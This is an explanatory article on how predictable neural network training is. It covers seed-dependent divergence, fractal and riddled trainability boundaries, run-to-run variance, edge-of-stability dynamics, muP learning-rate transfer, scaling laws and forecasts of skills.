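Whether a training run diverges can depend on its random seed, the number that fixes all the random choices, such as the starting weights. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) mixed random tokens into clean text and trained each model with 20 different seeds. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed at least 0.5 above its previous minimum for 600 steps. On clean text, no run diverged at any model size. With 15 per cent noise, they show four runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter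 model that differ only in the seed, and two diverged.

Noise drawn from five different tokens was more harmful than noise drawn from the whole vocabulary, but whether those five were common or rare made almost no difference. Inserting noise between the real tokens did more damage than overwriting them. Making the network deeper raised the risk of divergence far more than making it wider, and a 35-layer model diverged in 15 per cent of runs with only 5 per cent noise. The noise was artificial, and for the tests of model size the team used the most harmful kind it had found. Although the update rule was fully known, the team needed hundreds of training runs to discover these effects.

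### When a step is too large

The simplest way for training to fail can be worked out by hand. Take a single parameter with the loss $L=\tfrac12c\theta^2$, a parabola with its minimum at zero. The constant $c$ is its curvature. The slope is $c\theta$, so gradient descent gives

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta c\,\theta_t=(1-\eta c)\,\theta_t$$

Each step multiplies $\theta$ by the same factor. The parameter approaches the minimum only if that factor lies between −1 and 1, so the learning rate $\eta$ must be below $2/c$. Above that, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. For a curvature of 10, the threshold is 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.19, the factor is −0.9, and after 50 steps the parameter is about 0.5 per cent of its starting value. With a learning rate of 0.21, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps it is 117 times its starting value.

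A network has a different curvature in each direction. If two copies of it differ by a tiny amount $\delta$, one step of gradient descent changes the difference to

$$\delta_{t+1}=(I-\eta H)\,\delta_t$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H$ is the matrix of curvatures at the current parameters. The difference grows in any direction whose curvature is above $2/\eta$. It also grows where the curvature is negative, as on top of a ridge, whatever the learning rate.

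On a parabola, training diverges if the learning rate crosses the threshold. The curvature of a real loss varies, so a parameter that overshoots may land somewhere flatter and settle down again. Danovski and colleagues cite several studies in which networks trained well at or above the theoretical limit, with a loss that fell unevenly but faster than at lower learning rates. Crossing the threshold therefore doesn't mean a run will fail, because what happens next depends on the shape of the loss further away.

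### Sensitivity and fractal boundaries

Researchers noticed early that tiny changes to a network's starting weights could alter the result of training. In 1990 Kolen and Pollack, in *Back Propagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions*, trained a nine-parameter network on the "exclusive or" function, whose output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They varied two of the starting weights from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.1 and held the rest fixed, so each picture of the results took 40,000 training runs. Fast and failed runs formed intricate patterns in these pictures. With the simpler "or" function, the researchers magnified one region repeatedly and kept finding new detail, with boundaries that resembled fractals.

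They wrote that this makes no difference in engineering, "where only the solution matters", because anyone can copy a good set of weights. It does matter to scientists who want to repeat an experiment. The pictures also covered starting weights far larger than the usual limit of 0.5, and training rarely failed below that limit.

In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) varied the training settings instead of the starting weights. His network has 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and 272 parameters, and in the basic version it is trained on 272 random data points. He gave the two layers separate learning rates and trained the network for 500 steps at each point of a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of rates, always from the same starting weights. He then zoomed in on the boundary between rates at which training works and rates at which it diverges, doubling the magnification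 about 50 times. One such sequence of images required about 800 million training runs.

The boundary stayed intricate over more than ten powers of ten in scale. Five variations gave the same result, including one with a single data point and one with random batches. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), which reports similar boundaries for small transformers, gives his fractal dimensions as 1.17 to 1.98. A smooth line has dimension 1 and a filled area has dimension 2. If the boundary has dimension $D$, the share of the image where a shift of size $\varepsilon$ in the settings changes the outcome is proportional to $\varepsilon^{2-D}$. Setting the learning rates ten times more precisely cuts that share to about a seventh if $D=1.17$, but reduces it by less than 5 per cent if $D=1.98$.

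These numbers apply only near the boundary. Sohl-Dickstein picked the regions by hand and calls the images "inevitably biased". He also gives a counterexample in which the first layer's learning rate is close to zero. Only the last layer learns, so the problem becomes linear regression with a closed-form solution, and the boundary is not fractal. Far from any boundary, a small change in the learning rate has a small effect. However, he notes that the best settings are often close to the edge of divergence, so an engineer searching for them will tend to end up where results are hard to predict.

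Fractal trainability boundaries don't seem to be unique to neural networks. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) reports that gradient descent on a single parameter also has one, once a cosine ripple on the loss is strong enough to create regions of negative curvature.

Danovski and colleagues measured how fast nearby runs separate. They changed each starting parameter of the iris network by at most $10^{-8}$ and tracked the distance between the original run and the altered ones. With a learning rate of 0.01, the runs drifted apart slowly and irregularly, while their loss curves were indistinguishable. With a learning rate of 1, the distance at first grew exponentially, by an average of 39 per cent per step (0.33 in natural logarithm), a rate that would multiply a difference by 100 million in 56 steps. With a learning rate of 5, the loss jumped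 about and the network was usually no better than guessing.

The average of 0.33 is slightly too high because the team left out the roughly 10 per cent of starting points without clear exponential growth. At a learning rate of 1, the growth also stopped early in training, and the loss then settled close to zero. Individual runs are hard to predict, like individual eddies in chaotic turbulence, but the network still learns to recognize irises. A larger network that reads handwritten digits behaved similarly and learned fastest at learning rates where nearby runs separated exponentially.

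### Riddled basins

*Riddled basin geometry sets fundamental limits to predictability and reproducibility* (Ly and Gong, 2025) makes the strongest claim of unpredictability. The basin of an outcome is the set of all starting points that lead to it. A basin is riddled if every starting point in it has others arbitrarily close by that lead to a different outcome. A riddled basin therefore has no interior, unlike a basin with an ordinary fractal boundary, where most starting points lie some distance inside.

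Their first example has two hidden neurons and four weights:

$$f(x)=\tfrac12\left[u_1\tanh(\sqrt2\,w_1x)+u_2\tanh(\sqrt2\,w_2x)\right]$$

Swapping the two neurons doesn't change the function the network computes. If they start with identical weights, they receive identical corrections, so training can never make them differ. When Ly and Gong trained the network on eight random data points with a learning rate of 2.5, most runs ended with the two neurons either identical or exact opposites.

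When the neurons are almost identical, the difference between them shrinks on average, at a rate of 0.0645 per step. But the network's path within the set is chaotic, and it sometimes passes through regions where the difference grows because the curvature is negative or above $2/\eta$. The difference grew in 25 per cent of 32-step stretches, 9 per cent of 128-step stretches and 0.8 per cent of 512-step stretches. A long enough run through these regions can therefore push the neurons apart and send the network elsewhere, however close together they started.

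Ly and Gong then measured how often a change of size $\varepsilon$ in the starting weights leads to a different outcome. The probability of a different outcome was proportional to $\varepsilon^{0.0126}$, so halving it would require specifying the starting weights almost $10^{24}$ times more precisely.

They repeated the test with a deep image-recognition network, VGG-12, on handwritten digits with half of the labels randomized. They trained it from a grid of 65,025 starting points, with the data in the same order each time. The runs reached 1,772 different outcomes, distinguished by which neurons in the last hidden layer had shrunk to zero. The probability of a different outcome did not fall measurably as they reduced $\varepsilon$ by ten orders of magnitude. Even when they changed only the last bit of the starting parameters, just 60.7 per cent of the altered networks reached a chosen reference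 outcome. They ran this test on ordinary processors with fully repeatable arithmetic, so random hardware errors can't explain the result.

From this they conclude that the outcome of training is undecidable and that no method can find it faster than following the run to its end. One of their four-weight runs followed the chaotic path for about 94,000 passes through the data before suddenly diverging. But this undecidability applies to runs of unlimited length that start from exact real numbers, just as the spectral gap theorem applies to infinite grids. An actual training run has finite precision and stops after a set number of steps, so a computer can always find its outcome by carrying it out. The experiments don't settle whether a faster method exists for finite runs.

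The outcome they tested also matters to few users. Someone who wants a network to read postcodes, for example, doesn't mind which neurons vanish. Ly and Gong acknowledge that riddling does not predict how much accuracy varies, and report that performance stays close to the best value from run to run.

### Hardness in the worst case

Some results on the difficulty of training apply to every method, including ones nobody has invented. In *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete* (2021), Mikkel Abrahamsen, Linda Kleist and Tillmann Miltzow studied the problem of deciding whether a given network has any weights that bring its error on given data below a given threshold. They proved that this is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Most experts believe that such problems are harder than anything in NP, partly because a solution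 may be hard even to write down. The solutions of $x^2=2$, for example, have infinitely many digits.

Their proof uses networks with specially arranged connections. Daniel Bertschinger and colleagues later extended it to ordinary, fully connected networks with one hidden layer, two inputs and two outputs. Both proofs use data designed to be difficult, like the sequences in the hardness proofs for protein folding.

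In practice, training only has to find weights that give a low loss, which is easier than finding the best possible weights. Gradient descent slows to a halt where the slope is close to zero. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2021), by John Fearnley, Paul Goldberg, Alexandros Hollender and Rahul Savani, proves that finding a point where it stops can be hard even for a smooth function of two variables on a square. This problem is among the hardest in a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known fast general method.

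The result depends on the accuracy required. For a smooth loss, gradient descent with a suitable learning rate reaches a slope below $\varepsilon$ in a number of steps at most proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. Each extra decimal place can therefore multiply the number of steps by 100, which is acceptable for two or three places but hopeless for 50. Engineers stop long before the slope is tiny. Neither theorem is about predicting what a given run will produce, and researchers still train useful networks every day.

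### How much repeated runs differ

As all of this suggests, two runs with different seeds give different networks. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), Summers and Dinneen found that changing a single bit of the starting weights made the final networks differ as much as changing all the random choices at once did. Networks can differ in their weights, in their answers to particular questions, or in their overall quality, and a difference in one does not imply a difference in the others.

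Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The best run scored 1.4 points higher than the worst, which is more than the usual gap between the two best methods on this test.

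To test whether the highest-scoring networks were really better, he split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other. Their higher scores came from which images happened to be in the test. He also compared two photographs, one that 36.2 per cent of the networks classified correctly and another that 60.7 per cent did. If errors on the two were independent, 21.97 per cent of the networks should get both right, and 21.83 per cent did.

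Independent errors on $n$ images, where image $i$ is misclassified in a fraction $\epsilon_i$ of runs, give the test accuracy a variance of

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\epsilon_i(1-\epsilon_i)$$

For CIFAR-10 this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured one was 0.149. The small excess is all that remains for real differences in quality. Jordan estimated these as the standard deviation of true accuracy, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images, and did the same for other tasks:

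| Task | Standard deviation of true accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, full training | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10, a sixteenth of the training | 0.52 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.034 |
| Sketches, network trained on photographs | 0.257 |
| Fine-tuning BERT-Base (a language model) | 0.21 |
| Fine-tuning BERT-Large | 2.08 |

Two well-trained networks disagree about many individual images but have almost the same true accuracy. Networks vary much more, however, on images unlike their training data, and fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a new task, can be unstable. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports large differences between five seeds on several language tasks. Jordan found that the best learning rate for CIFAR-10 was roughly the largest one that did not add real variation in quality.

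### Repeated runs of language models

Language models can also train in similar ways yet give different answers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Most followed very similar paths, improving at about the same steps. But when two models of the same size answered multiple-choice questions, their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. If the models chose each of four options equally often, that would mean giving the same answer to about 62 per cent of the questions.

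Two of the ten largest models did clearly worse than the others after sudden jumps in their loss. Van der Wal and colleagues could identify these runs from statistics of the parameters, even with a statistical model fitted to smaller networks. But they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably, so the method saves little computation.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) used the same collection to track how models' predicted probabilities changed during training. From about step 16 to step 256, models with different seeds became more alike, because they were all learning how common each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they moved apart as they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, while the smallest ended about as different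 from each other as they had started. The loss fell throughout, so models can improve steadily while becoming less alike. Predictions were most consistent across seeds for common words and grammatical words such as "the", and least consistent for rare words.

The loss varies very little between runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports training a 300-million-parameter model five times under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the order of the data changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects combined as independent errors do, the last figure would be 0.0105. Either change alone apparently produces most of the variation, which is consistent with the single-bit result. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation of only 0.0027 at the best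 settings.

In the largest of these tests, Agrusa and colleagues compared three repeated runs of a trillion tokens each. Their best 4-bit method improved on the previous one by 0.24 percentage points of training loss for the 8-billion-parameter model, and the repeated runs differed by less than that.

Particular skills are less predictable than the loss. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), models with 1.3 billion parameters were trained on 100 billion tokens from eight seeds, and their accuracy on standard tests varied greatly even when the order of the data was fixed. Their perplexity, a measure calculated from the loss, was relatively stable. Small effects of a training method can even change sign from run to run. Some researchers briefly train a model on artificial languages, such as strings of matched brackets, before training it on real text. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*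 (2026), this helped 154-million-parameter models in some runs and harmed them in others with identical settings. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that at 3 billion parameters, the gains on two tests of predicting how a text continues persisted in all three seeds, but the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.

Repeating the largest training runs to measure this variation would take too much computing. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes instead measuring how much test scores fluctuate among the last few saved versions of the model, which requires only one run.

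## What theory already predicts about training

A theory of training does not have to follow every weight. An engineer can use the Reynolds number to tell whether the water in a pipe will be turbulent without computing the eddies. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, April 2026) argues that researchers are starting to find similar shortcuts for neural networks. It proposes the name "learning mechanics", modelled on statistical mechanics, for a theory that would derive averages over many weights and examples from a full description of training.

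In their view, the obstacle is complexity and not opacity. Researchers can inspect every part of a training run, but the parts interact nonlinearly in a huge number of dimensions, and nobody has a simple description of the data. Simon and colleagues offer five kinds of evidence that there are regularities beneath this complexity:

| Evidence | Example from neural networks | Counterpart in physics |
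|---|---|---|
| Cases with exact solutions | Networks without nonlinear functions | The hydrogen atom |
| Simplifying limits | Infinitely wide networks | A gas of infinitely many molecules |
| Simple measured laws | Scaling laws | Boyle's law |
| Hyperparameters with separable effects | Learning rate and width | The Reynolds number |
| Behaviour shared by different systems | Similar internal representations | Critical phenomena |

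Of the five kinds of evidence, shared behaviour across networks is the furthest from giving numerical predictions. The other four have produced formulas that can be tested against training runs. Image generators with different architectures can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures, and the internal representations of language models grow more like those of vision models as the language models improve. But the amount of convergence researchers find depends heavily on how they measure similarity.

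### A network with an exact solution

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear function between them. Such a network just multiplies its input by one matrix after another. The data contain a number of patterns that link inputs to outputs, and each has a strength $s$ that can be calculated before training. With two layers of weights, learning one pattern means making the product of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, equal to $s$. Gradient descent on the loss $\tfrac12(s-ab)^2$, in small steps, gives

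$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=b\,(s-ab),\qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt}=a\,(s-ab)$$

where $t$ counts passes through the data and $\tau$ is 1 divided by the learning rate. If $a$ and $b$ start out equal, their product $u=ab$ obeys

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=2u\,(s-u),\qquad\text{so}\qquad u(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/u_0}$$

where $u_0$ is the starting value. Growth is slow at the start because $u$ is small, and slow at the end because $s-u$ is small, so the curve is S-shaped. The network has learned half of the pattern after a time

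$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\right)$$

The time a network with two layers of weights takes to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to the pattern's strength, apart from a logarithmic factor that changes little. With the learning rate of 0.0005 and starting value of one millionth that Saxe and colleagues used, a pattern of strength 10 is half learned after about 1,610 passes, and a pattern of strength 5 after about 3,090. The stronger pattern goes from 10 to 90 per cent learned in only about 440 passes. The long wait and sudden rise come from multiplying two weights that both start near zero. A network with one layer of weights would obey $\tau\,du/dt=s-u$, and would learn both patterns at the same rate with no initial plateau.

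Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on 32 items with 1,000 features each, related like the branches of a family tree. The strongest patterns in such data are the broadest distinctions, so the network learns those before the finer ones. The curves matched linear networks with small random starting weights reasonably well. They also matched a network with a nonlinear function, although Saxe and colleagues cautioned that this match probably depends on the task.

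The exact solution requires uncorrelated inputs, a small learning rate and starting weights that keep the patterns from interfering with each other. A more serious restriction is that a linear network of any depth can compute only what a single matrix can, so it cannot learn the "exclusive or" function that Kolen and Pollack used in 1990. The formula removes the need for training runs, but those runs had no practical use, because ordinary linear regression gives the final result directly. The formula is mainly useful as a guide to what to look for in real networks, which also often learn simple functions before complicated ones.

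### The edge of stability

Real networks often train well with curvature near $2/\eta$, the threshold above which gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ diverges on a parabola. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when each training step uses all the training data, the largest curvature of the loss, called the sharpness, tends to rise to this threshold and then hover there for much of the remaining training. In one run with a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached the threshold of 200 at about step 2,900. After that, the loss often rose for a few steps but kept falling over longer periods.

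*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) builds on earlier work by Damian to explain why the run doesn't diverge. The loss landscape can be pictured as a valley that gets narrower further along. Once the valley is too narrow for the learning rate, the network bounces between the walls with growing swings. But the walls also slope slightly towards the wider part of the valley, and this slope gets stronger the higher the network climbs. The bouncing therefore pushes the network back to the wider part, where the curvature is lower.

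If $\bar w$ is the average position, $x$ the displacement along the steepest direction $v$, and $S$ the sharpness, then the slope at the displaced point is

$$\nabla L(\bar w+xv)\approx\nabla L(\bar w)+xS\,v+\tfrac12x^2\,\nabla S(\bar w)$$

The middle term averages to zero because $x$ is positive as often as negative. The last one doesn't, because $x^2$ is never negative. If $\sigma^2$ is the average of $x^2$, the averaged path follows

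$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\left[\nabla L+\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S\right]$$

The unknown $\sigma^2$ creates a closure problem like the one in turbulence, where engineers fill the gap with fitted constants. Cohen and colleagues could avoid this because they knew from experiments that the sharpness stays at $2/\eta$. Only one value of $\sigma^2$ makes that happen:

$$\sigma^2=\frac{2\,\nabla S\cdot(-\nabla L)}{\|\nabla S\|^2}$$

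The numerator is the rate at which the sharpness would rise if the network simply moved downhill. The resulting smooth path is called a central flow, and a more general version covers several unstable directions at once.

To test it, they trained six kinds of small network, including a transformer, and computed the central flow alongside each run from the same starting weights. The flow generally stayed close to the training run, and it predicted the smoothed loss curve and the size of the oscillations. They also derived a flow for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. Without its curvature term, this flow moved into sharper regions, had to take smaller steps, and reduced the loss more slowly. RMSProp's oscillations therefore seem to speed up training.

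The theory has not been proved yet. It applies only to training on the full dataset at every step, whereas language models train on a new batch each time. It also leaves out momentum, and it is less accurate at large learning rates and for networks with abrupt nonlinear functions such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. At very high learning rates, real training sometimes diverges midway, but the central flow never does. Nobody has a general explanation for why the sharpness rises.

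So far, central flows have not replaced any training runs. Computing one takes far more computation than the run it describes, because the computer must repeatedly estimate the largest curvatures and how they change. Cohen and colleagues present the flow as a tool for understanding optimizers, and suggest that engineers who want the averaged path should average the weights during an ordinary run.

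### Carrying a learning rate from a small network to a large one

The result that has saved the most computation came from studying infinitely wide networks. As the number of neurons in each layer grows, each neuron matters less, and the outcome of training depends on how the weights are scaled. With one scaling, which theorists call "lazy", the weights barely move during training and the outcome can be calculated almost exactly, but the network's internal features don't change. With another, called "rich", the features adapt to the data.

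The same contrast appears in small networks. Simon and colleagues trained a network of 200 neurons to imitate one with three neurons. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 30, the loss fell even though the weights hardly moved. When they multiplied it by 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with those of the three neurons.

*Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) uses the rich scaling to solve a practical problem with the usual settings, under which the best learning rate depends on a network's width. A rate tuned on a small network can therefore ruin the training of a large one. In the paper's test on small photographs, the best rate with the usual settings shifted by about a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192.

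Their simplest example shows why. Let a network with $n$ hidden neurons and no nonlinear function compute $f(x)=(V\cdot U)\,x$, where $U$ and $V$ are lists of $n$ weights. The entries of $U$ start with a typical size of 1, and those of $V$ with a typical size of $1/\sqrt n$. A step of gradient descent adds a multiple $\theta$ of each list to the other, so the new output is

$$\left(V\cdot U+\theta\,U\cdot U+\theta\,V\cdot V+\theta^2\,U\cdot V\right)x$$

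The term $U\cdot U$ is a sum of $n$ squares that average 1, so it is about $n$. The same step therefore changes the output 32 times as much at width 8,192 as at width 256. Lowering the learning rate for the whole network does not fix this, because some layers, such as the one that represents individual words, would hardly learn.

The maximal update parametrization, or muP, sets how each layer's initial weights and learning rate scale with width. In this example, it starts the entries of $V$ at a typical size of $1/n$, divides the learning rate of $V$ by $n$, and multiplies the learning rate of $U$ by $n$. The two large terms become $\theta\,U\cdot U/n$ and $\theta n\,V\cdot V$, which are both about $\theta$ at any width. For Adam, muP divides the hidden layers' learning rate by the width, so increasing the width from 256 to 4,096 reduces that rate by a factor of 16. Engineers can then tune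 one overall learning rate on a narrow network and use it for a wide one.

Yang and colleagues tried this on BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters. They tested 256 combinations of settings on a model with 13 million parameters, training each for a tenth of the usual number of steps. All 256 small runs took about as much computation as training BERT-large once. With the chosen settings, BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned published version. When they copied settings from the small model without muP, training diverged.

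They also tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 using a model with 40 million parameters. The tuning took 7 per cent of the computation needed to train the large model. The tuned model's final loss was 1.98, against 2.03 for a repeat of the original, but part of this gain may have come from its different form of attention and from its more precise arithmetic, which was adopted after numerical problems.

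### Where the transfer fails

The infinite-width limit does not determine how quickly real networks approach it. For muP to be useful, the best learning rate must stabilize at a modest width, while the loss must keep improving beyond that width to make a larger network worth training. Both happen in practice, but Yang and colleagues called this a theoretical puzzle, and later work has explained only part of it.

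Experiments, not the theory, support transferring the best settings from a small model to deeper networks, longer training and larger batches. Transfer worked in most tests when the small model had a width of at least about 256 and trained for at least 5,000 steps. But the best size for the starting weights did not carry over well to deeper networks, and transfer across depth failed altogether for one common transformer design.

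Settings that prevent overfitting don't transfer either, because they depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the network. One of these, weight decay, shrinks every weight slightly at each step and also affects whether the learning rate transfers. In the usual version of Adam with weight decay, each step multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the decay setting. Since muP lowers $\eta$ in wide networks, it also weakens the decay. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) reports that learning rates then transfer poorly in longer runs, but transfer well if the factor is $1-\lambda$, which doesn't depend on $\eta$.

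The experiments there suggest that for most of training, this independent decay rather than muP makes wide and narrow networks learn at a similar pace. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) likewise cites research showing that muP works mainly early in training unless engineers adjust the decay. If so, the method works partly for a reason missing from the original derivation.

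*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that muP transferred the best learning rate from narrow models to wide ones, but that longer runs still needed a lower rate. The paper applies a rule in which the best rate is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of steps, so a run eight times as long needs half the learning rate. With both rules, engineers can tune on a small, short run and skip the learning-rate search at full size. The width rule came from theory, but muP does not supply the length rule, so that rule had to be checked by experiment.

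### Scaling laws

A scaling law predicts how low the loss will go. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss of language models falls as a power of the model's size, the amount of data and the computation used. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula that combines size and data:

$$L(N,D)=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The first term estimates the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other terms are the added loss from having a finite model and finite data. All five constants are fitted, so this is an effective law, like the formula for friction in a pipe.

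The fit used more than 400 training runs, with models of up to about 16 billion parameters. DeepMind then applied it to a much larger model. Its existing model Gopher had 280 billion parameters, and the formula implied that a smaller model trained on more text would do better for about the same amount of computation:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
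| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which clearly outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests. Comparing even five model sizes directly would have taken five training runs of Chinchilla's scale. The 400 smaller runs were also a large experiment, but engineers could reuse their result for other computing budgets.

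The details of the fit are less certain than the general trend. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI reconstructed the data from a published graph and found that this formula did not fit it well. Their corrected numbers reduce Chinchilla's predicted advantage over Gopher from about 0.06 to about 0.03.

For ten times the computation, Kaplan's earlier laws implied a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. Later studies traced much of the disagreement to details of the small runs, such as how researchers counted parameters and adjusted the learning rate. A law fitted to poorly tuned small models can therefore be precise and still lead to poor choices for large ones.

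Companies have nevertheless relied on such laws to predict the results of much larger training runs. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. OpenAI still had to train GPT-4, but the small runs gave it reason to expect that the full run would be worth the cost.

### Loss curves that fit on top of each other

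A scaling law usually gives only the final loss. In 2025 Shikai Qiu and colleagues found that the whole training curves of models of different sizes nearly coincide after rescaling. They trained each model on the amount of data that makes best use of its computation, subtracted the loss that no model could avoid, and rescaled each curve so that its computation and remaining loss both ended at 1. When the learning rate declined towards the end of training, the rescaled curves of different models differed by less than those of repeated runs of the same model with different random seeds.

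The formula above suggests why. For a fixed amount of computation, the best choice of $N$ and $D$ makes the data penalty a fixed multiple $r$ of the size penalty. With the fitted exponents, $r=0.34/0.28\approx1.21$. If the formula also holds partway through training, then after a fraction $x$ of the run the rescaled loss is

$$\frac{1+r\,x^{-0.28}}{1+r}$$

The model's size has dropped out, so halfway through training the remaining loss should be about 12 per cent above its final value for small and large models alike. By adding a simple model of the noise from random batches to a similar argument, Qiu and colleagues explained why a declining learning rate makes the match so close.

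The curves stopped matching when the team scaled the hyperparameters badly, so an engineer can train a few small models, compare a large run with their shared curve, and notice early if something is wrong. Shane Bergsma and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras later reported the same behaviour in a family of language models, and used it to detect faults and stop unpromising runs early. The method requires several successful smaller runs for comparison.

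### Attempts to derive the exponents

Nobody chose the exponents 0.34 and 0.28, and Simon and colleagues list predicting such exponents in advance as an open problem. They think the structure of the data probably influences the exponents most, though architecture and optimizer may matter too.

The deep linear network suggests one way a smooth power law can arise from many sudden steps. Suppose the $k$-th strongest pattern in the data has strength $k^{-0.6}$. A pattern takes a time of roughly $1/s$ to learn, where $s$ is its strength, so by time $t$ the network has learned about the first $t^{1/0.6}$ patterns. The error is the sum of the squared strengths of the patterns not yet learned, which is proportional to $t^{-1/3}$. Each pattern has its own S-shaped learning curve, but the total error falls smoothly, by about a fifth each time the training time doubles. The exponent $-1/3$ depends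 only on the 0.6, which someone would have to measure in the data.

In 2026 Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues tried to do this for real text. They used two properties of language that can be measured without training a network. The correlation between two tokens falls roughly as $n^{-p}$, where $n$ is the distance between them. The uncertainty about the next token falls as more of the preceding text is known, and with $n$ preceding tokens it approaches its limit as $n^{-q}$.

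With $D$ tokens of training text, random noise hides correlations weaker than about $1/\sqrt D$. The model can therefore learn to use context only up to a distance where $n^{-p}=D^{-1/2}$, which gives $n=D^{1/(2p)}$. Putting this distance into the second law gives an avoidable loss proportional to

$$D^{-q/(2p)}$$

For example, if $p$ were 1 and $q$ were 0.4, the exponent would be 0.2. Cagnetta and colleagues report that the formula, which has no numbers fitted to the training results, closely matched the exponents they measured for small transformers trained on children's stories and Wikipedia articles.

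This derives an exponent that researchers had previously only measured. But it covers only the case where data is the bottleneck, on two fairly small collections of text, and doesn't give the exponent for model size. Simon and colleagues count it as progress but maintain that no method yet predicts exponents reliably in realistic settings. Even with an exponent, engineers still need a few training runs to find the constants required to forecast the loss.

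### Forecasting particular skills

Most users care about what a model can do, and the loss is an imperfect guide to that. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right. If accuracy per step rises from 80 to 90 to 95 per cent as models grow, the success rate on the task rises from about 1 to 12 to 36 per cent. Small models would show almost no ability on the task, despite steady improvement at each step. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many skills seem to appear suddenly because of scoring methods like this, and that the jumps disappear when researchers use a score that gives partial credit.

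Even with a better measure of performance, results on individual tasks can be hard to predict. A model's answer to a multiple-choice question depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one, and these can change in different ways as the model grows. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalysed published results and found that performance followed a predictable trend on only 39 per cent of tasks. On the others, it improved irregularly, stayed flat or got worse with size. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment could also change the trend completely.

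Forecasts of performance on selected tasks have sometimes been accurate. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its computation. For Llama 3, released in 2024, Meta first predicted how much probability the model would assign to the correct answers on a science test, then converted that into accuracy. The forecast extrapolated across about four orders of magnitude in computation and was only slightly too low.

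But OpenAI also described a test on which larger models had been doing worse, until GPT-4 answered almost every question correctly. Anyone extending the earlier trend would have predicted a worse score. Successful forecasts for some skills are therefore weak evidence that forecasts will work for a new one, especially when the developers chose which tasks to report. For most skills, developers still have to train the model before they can measure how well it does.

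### Can this become a theory of large models?

The most obvious objection is that able people have looked for a theory of neural networks for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that large successful networks are recent, that experiments on them are quick and precise, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. These are reasons to keep trying, but they give little indication of how far the theory will get.

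Some people argue that the field lacks a theory of data, because networks can only generalize by exploiting structure in the data they learn from. Simon and colleagues think it needs both that theory and one of how networks learn the structure. The attempt to derive exponents from text supports their view, since it required both measurements of language and an argument about what a model can learn from limited data.

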